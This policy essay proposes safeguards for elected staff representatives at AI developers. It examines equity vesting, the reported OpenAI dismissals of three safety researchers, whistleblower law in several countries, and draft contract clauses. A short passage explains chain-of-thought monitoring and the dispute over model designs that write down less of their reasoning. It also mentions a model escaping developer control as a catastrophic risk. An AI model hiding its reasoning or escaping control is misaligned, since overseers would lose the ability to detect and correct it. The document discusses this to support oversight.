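After a dismissal, twelve more months of ordinary vesting would be more sensible than vesting the whole grant at once, because a representative with $34.5 million unvested might welcome a dismissal that released all of it. In the example above, the twelve months would preserve $1 million at the original price, or $14.8 million at the price in the last column. The company would have an incentive to claim she was dismissed for misconduct, so vesting should continue until an independent arbitrator decides whether she was.

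A company can guarantee a representative access to share sales at very little cost. Her contract could promise her the same price, timing and limits as colleagues with similar service, including after she leaves. She could also sign a preset trading plan before taking office. That would reduce her financial interest in the share price over time and make it safer to show her secret test results, since she could not rush to sell after reading them. Anthropic's plans are similarly meant to let executives discuss sensitive information more openly, since staff cannot trade on it. However, she might sell too early. Employees who sold in April received less than a third of the November offer price.

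Fixing a representative's pay for her term stops a manager from using annual reviews to reward or punish her. German law requires a works council member's pay to keep up with that of comparable colleagues who progress normally in their careers, during the term and for a year after it. A formula like this should cover new share grants as well as salary. Someone who would have advanced faster than those colleagues may still lose money, which could put good candidates off.

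Generous pay can also compromise a representative's independence. In 2023 Germany's highest criminal court held that managers who overpay works council members can be guilty of criminal breach of trust. The case concerned Volkswagen, where the council's chairman had received as much as €750,000 in a year. In the United States, the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 generally makes it a crime for an employer to pay a representative of its employees, with an exception for pay the representative earns as an employee. A company should therefore protect a representative's normal pay and equity, but not offer a bonus for serving.

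The role would be more attractive to working researchers if they had a right to return to their old post or an equivalent one. The promise should include time to catch up, since AI research can change a lot during a two-year absence. It would inconvenience the company, which might have reorganised a researcher's team by then, and it would not stop her new manager from ignoring her. Part-time service would keep her skills fresher but leave her current manager with more influence over her.

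Recusal works for narrow conflicts. A representative should not take part in decisions about her own pay or review a model she helped build. An elected deputy can replace her in those cases. But she cannot recuse herself from every decision that affects the share price, because that would include almost every important release.

Outside candidates who have never worked for the company avoid most of these problems because they have no unvested shares and no manager there. The chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust receives a fixed annual fee, and a staff representative from outside could be paid similarly. By contrast, under Anthropic's new policy, outside directors receive $325,000 a year in shares and $100,000 in cash, so about three-quarters of their basic pay depends on the share price.

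An outsider knows less about the systems than an employee does and hears less gossip. She may also hope for a job at the company later, so her contract should bar her from working there for a year or two after her term and pay her enough to make that acceptable. Because staff will tell a colleague things they would not tell a stranger, an employee who has protected equity and an outside technical adviser is probably a better choice for most developers.

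## Dismissal, confidentiality and protection against retaliation

A company can dismiss a staff representative within hours if it accuses her of mishandling secrets, and American employers rarely have to give her written reasons. The best-documented recent case at an AI developer is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. None was an elected representative, but they dealt with outside evaluators and pressed executives about risks, which is much of what a representative would do.

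### The dismissals at OpenAI

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something harmful. The dispute grew out of discussions over the summer, among staff at AI companies, about new designs that would reason for longer but write less of it down. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Mint, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

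OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, carry out a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, argued internally that METR needed more access, while a vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

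On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Korbak wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

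OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI said in an internal memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers published their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI repeated its position publicly the next morning, citing "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

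| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, with a hint that he had leaked | He never shared company secrets, and he kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

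All three deny being The Information's source, and so does Greenblatt. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself, which leaves unclear what it objected to. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours about a memo to the board that nobody had raised with them.

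The public therefore does not know which information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, or who received it. OpenAI's silence on these points is not much evidence either way. A company might say little because its case is weak, or for legitimate reasons such as protecting former staff's privacy, avoiding a lawsuit or keeping the information secret.

Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. According to the newsletter thezvi, Aschenbrenner says that the company told him exactly what he had done, and that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she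 denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. No lawsuit, Board charge or independent finding about the October dismissals had turned up by December. The three have until about the start of April 2027 to file a charge with the Board.

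### How American law would test such a dismissal

Employers in California can generally dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. An employee who wants to challenge her dismissal therefore has to find a law that forbids the employer's motive.

For employees who acted together over their working conditions, the test comes from the Board's decision in *Wright Line* (1980), which the Supreme Court accepted in 1983. It covers dismissals where the employer may have had both a lawful and an unlawful motive. The general counsel must first show that the employee did something the NLRA protects, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility to it contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Wright Line had dismissed an inspector, a leading union supporter, for allegedly falsifying production records.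 It failed to prove that it would have done so anyway, partly because it had been more lenient about similar discrepancies.

Safety researchers may never reach the second stage, because a campaign that mainly concerns the public's safety is probably unprotected. They would have a stronger case if they had jointly asked for clear rules on when the company could discipline staff for talking to auditors. The Board would then look at the timing of the dismissal, whether the company's explanation had changed, and how the company had treated others who did the same thing. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Evidence that colleagues used them for work and kept their jobs would help him. OpenAI's case would be stronger if it could show that it had a written policy before the summer and had already dismissed others for the same breach.

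The company would not necessarily have to prove that a leak took place. An honest and reasonable belief that it did is often enough, provided the employer acted on that belief. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Burnup & Sims* (1964), where an employer had dismissed two organisers because it believed a false report that they had threatened to use dynamite. The Court held that good faith was no defence, because the organisers were accused of misconduct during their organising and had not committed it. This rule could protect a representative wrongly accused of leaking during a protected meeting, but probably not an engineer accused of leaking a model design over dinner.

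OpenAI's researchers had no union, so they had no right under the NLRA to bring a colleague when the security team interviewed them and asked for their phones. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that an employee with a union may insist on having a representative at an interview that they reasonably fear will lead to discipline, but since 2004 the Board has refused to extend that right to employees without a union.

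A case can also take years. The first charge over the SpaceX open letter came in November 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Criticizing Elon Musk got SpaceX employees fired, complaint to NLRB says* (2022), and the Board dropped the case more than three years later.

### Secrets and rules about secrets

OpenAI has strong reasons to guard its designs. On 13 October federal agents arrested one of its engineers, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Five people familiar with the company told NDTV that staff had warned for years about lax controls, and that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects. This explains why OpenAI would become stricter, but if controls had been lax for years, employees could reasonably have been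 unsure where the new limits were.

The Board's current standard for confidentiality rules comes from *Stericycle* (2023). The general counsel must show that a rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights. The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the job and is thinking of organising. The employer can defend the rule by proving that it serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule could not. No decision replacing *Stericycle* was found, but it is an obvious candidate for reversal by the Board's new majority because the previous standard was much more favourable to employers.

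A rule against giving model weights or unreleased designs to outsiders would almost certainly pass. A rule against discussing "any internal matter" outside the company would probably fail, since it would stop staff from telling a union organiser what they earn. A ban on contacting outside safety groups without permission is harder to judge. A company could protect its secrets by restricting what staff say to these groups, so a ban on all unapproved contact looks broader than necessary.

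Since 2016, federal law has given immunity from trade secret liability to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or nonprofit evaluators.

### What whistleblower laws add

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, so they are little use to someone who reports dangerous but legal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues note that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter in June 2024. Newer rules partly fill the gap.

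| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending |
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to deal with a serious danger |
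| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | The company's channel or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A dismissed employee must show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons, which is a heavier burden than under *Wright Line*. She can ask a court for temporary relief in the meantime. An engineer who works on chips and happens to discover a danger has much less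 protection under SB 53, because assessing risk is not her job. However, an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager.

The three researchers worked on safety, so SB 53 may well cover them. If they warned executives or directors about a specific danger, the law could protect those warnings. A general worry about designs the company might adopt later could be too vague. Their messages to Greenblatt or METR are a bigger problem, because neither is on SB 53's list of recipients.

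Under the EU directive, once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had a justified reason unconnected with the report. She can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. These protections could help a researcher in Paris or Dublin, but a European court is unlikely to reinstate a researcher in San Francisco, even though she may send a report to European regulators.

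Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in the U.S. Senate in 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect employees who report "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI, as quoted by MeriTalk, whether or not the danger was illegal. An employee could complain to the Labor Department and then go to a federal court, which could order reinstatement and double back pay. Whistleblower Network News' *Senator* adds that no employment contract or arbitration agreement could waive these rights.

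According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. The bill has supporters in both parties, but even if it passed, it would not clearly protect a message to METR.

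### How Germany and Britain protect representatives

German law gives works council members the job security that the American researchers lacked. An employer generally cannot dismiss a member with notice during her term or for a year afterwards, unless it is closing the workplace or her department. It can dismiss her without notice only for a very serious reason, such as deliberately selling trade secrets, and must act within two weeks of learning the facts.

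During a member's term, the employer also needs the works council's consent to dismiss her. The council has three days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The employer can then ask a labour court to overrule the council, which is a safeguard in case the council is protecting a friend who is guilty of misconduct. The member remains employed until the court's decision is final. Candidates have similar protection from the time they are nominated, and those who lose keep some of it for six months after the result.

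British law mostly acts after the dismissal. An employment tribunal must treat the dismissal as unfair if the main reason was that the employee carried out her functions as a safety representative, however short her service. If she applies within seven days and the tribunal thinks she will probably win, it can order the employer to keep paying her until the full hearing. But no tribunal can force an unwilling employer to take her back permanently, and a wealthy AI developer might be willing to pay compensation instead.

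The British rules for representatives cover ordinary workplace safety. DeepMind's London researchers may find the general whistleblowing law more useful, because it protects workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. It offers the same early hearing as the rules for representatives. In America, the National Labor Relations Board can ask a federal court for a temporary order while a case is pending, but a 2024 Supreme Court ruling in a case involving Starbucks made those orders harder to get.

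### The companies' own channels

OpenAI (2026) summarises its Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to agencies such as the National Labor Relations Board, the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. Employees can raise a concern with a manager, human resources, compliance or legal, or anonymously through a hotline open since April 2024. The policy still forbids revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

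Management decides what happens after an employee makes a report. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and "certain issues" may reach the board's audit committee. OpenAI's security team also examined the three researchers' phones, so an employee's complaint about a leak investigation could go to the department investigating her. SB 53 adds some outside pressure by requiring large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it and brief directors every quarter. Neither the policy summary nor SB 53 gives an elected employee any part in the decision.

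In September 2026 OpenAI also introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend. Better reports about models would help a staff representative, but they would not determine who judges an employee accused of a leak.

Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company, could give staff another channel for raising concerns. Anthropic agreed in the autumn to give METR's assessors "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. Anthropic employees should share information with them, except in categories the company considers too likely to leak, including model architectures. The exception is understandable, but it covers the subject that worried the three OpenAI researchers. An Anthropic employee who thought a new architecture would hide a model's reasoning might be unable to explain why to METR.

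OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to thezvi, the assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI may also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

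These terms allow some useful work. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models and training records. But an employee's warning is often most valuable before any document confirms it, and OpenAI can keep such a warning out of the public report. All three dismissed researchers said the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which a staff representative would probably most want assessed.

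### Clauses for a representative's contract

Few of these laws protect a representative who talks to an outside evaluator, so her contract has to protect her. The terms below draw on German law and address the gaps that the OpenAI dispute exposed. The time limits are suggestions.

1. **What she may share freely.** She may tell all staff about their working conditions, the questions she has raised, and whether she has objected to a release. She may say that she has objected even if the reasons are secret.
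2. **What is secret.** The company marks confidential documents and says which kind of secret each contains. She must never share model weights, security credentials or customers' data. Sharing an unmarked document is misconduct only if a reasonable person in her post would have known it was secret.
3. **Who may receive confidential safety information.** The list should name her deputy, her technical adviser, the board's safety committee and the embedded assessors. They may see test results, incident logs and staff objections. She may also describe how a design affects people's ability to monitor a model, without giving details that would let someone copy it.
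4. **Lawyers and governments.** Nothing in the contract limits a disclosure that the law protects, and she does not have to tell the company about one.
5. **How she communicates.** The company provides a secure channel to each assessor before her term starts, and she keeps her messages for two years. If the channel fails, using another encrypted app is not in itself misconduct. Managers may not read the channel.
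6. **Accusations.** The company must tell her in writing within five working days of suspecting a breach. The notice says what she allegedly shared, when, with whom and which rule it broke.
7. **Who investigates.** An outside investigator, whom the company and the staff group chose before her term, reports within 15 working days. Nobody from security, human resources or the legal department may lead the inquiry. She may bring a companion to interviews, and only the investigator may ask to see her personal phone, for named contacts and dates.
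8. **Her position in the meantime.** The company may cut off her access to the systems at risk on the same day. Her pay and vesting continue, and her deputy takes over the confidential work.
9. **Who approves a dismissal.** The company needs the consent of the elected staff body, which has three working days to answer. If it refuses or stays silent, or if there is no such body, an independent arbitrator decides within ten working days. The company must prove a serious breach, and that it would have dismissed any other employee for it.
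10. **How long the protection lasts.** It starts when she is nominated and ends a year after her term.

Under these terms an accusation would take at most 33 working days to resolve, or between six and seven weeks. The danger from a suspected spy comes from her access, which the company can remove within minutes, and the police could still arrest her on the first day. Executives will object to keeping her on the payroll for that long, but paying one person for seven weeks would cost a frontier developer very little.

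The company will probably resist the ninth clause most, because it takes the final decision away from management. A weaker version would let the company dismiss a representative first and an arbitrator reinstate her later, much as American labour law does now. Staff should insist on approval before any dismissal, because a representative who is reinstated after a year will have missed half of a two-year term and every release decision made in that year.
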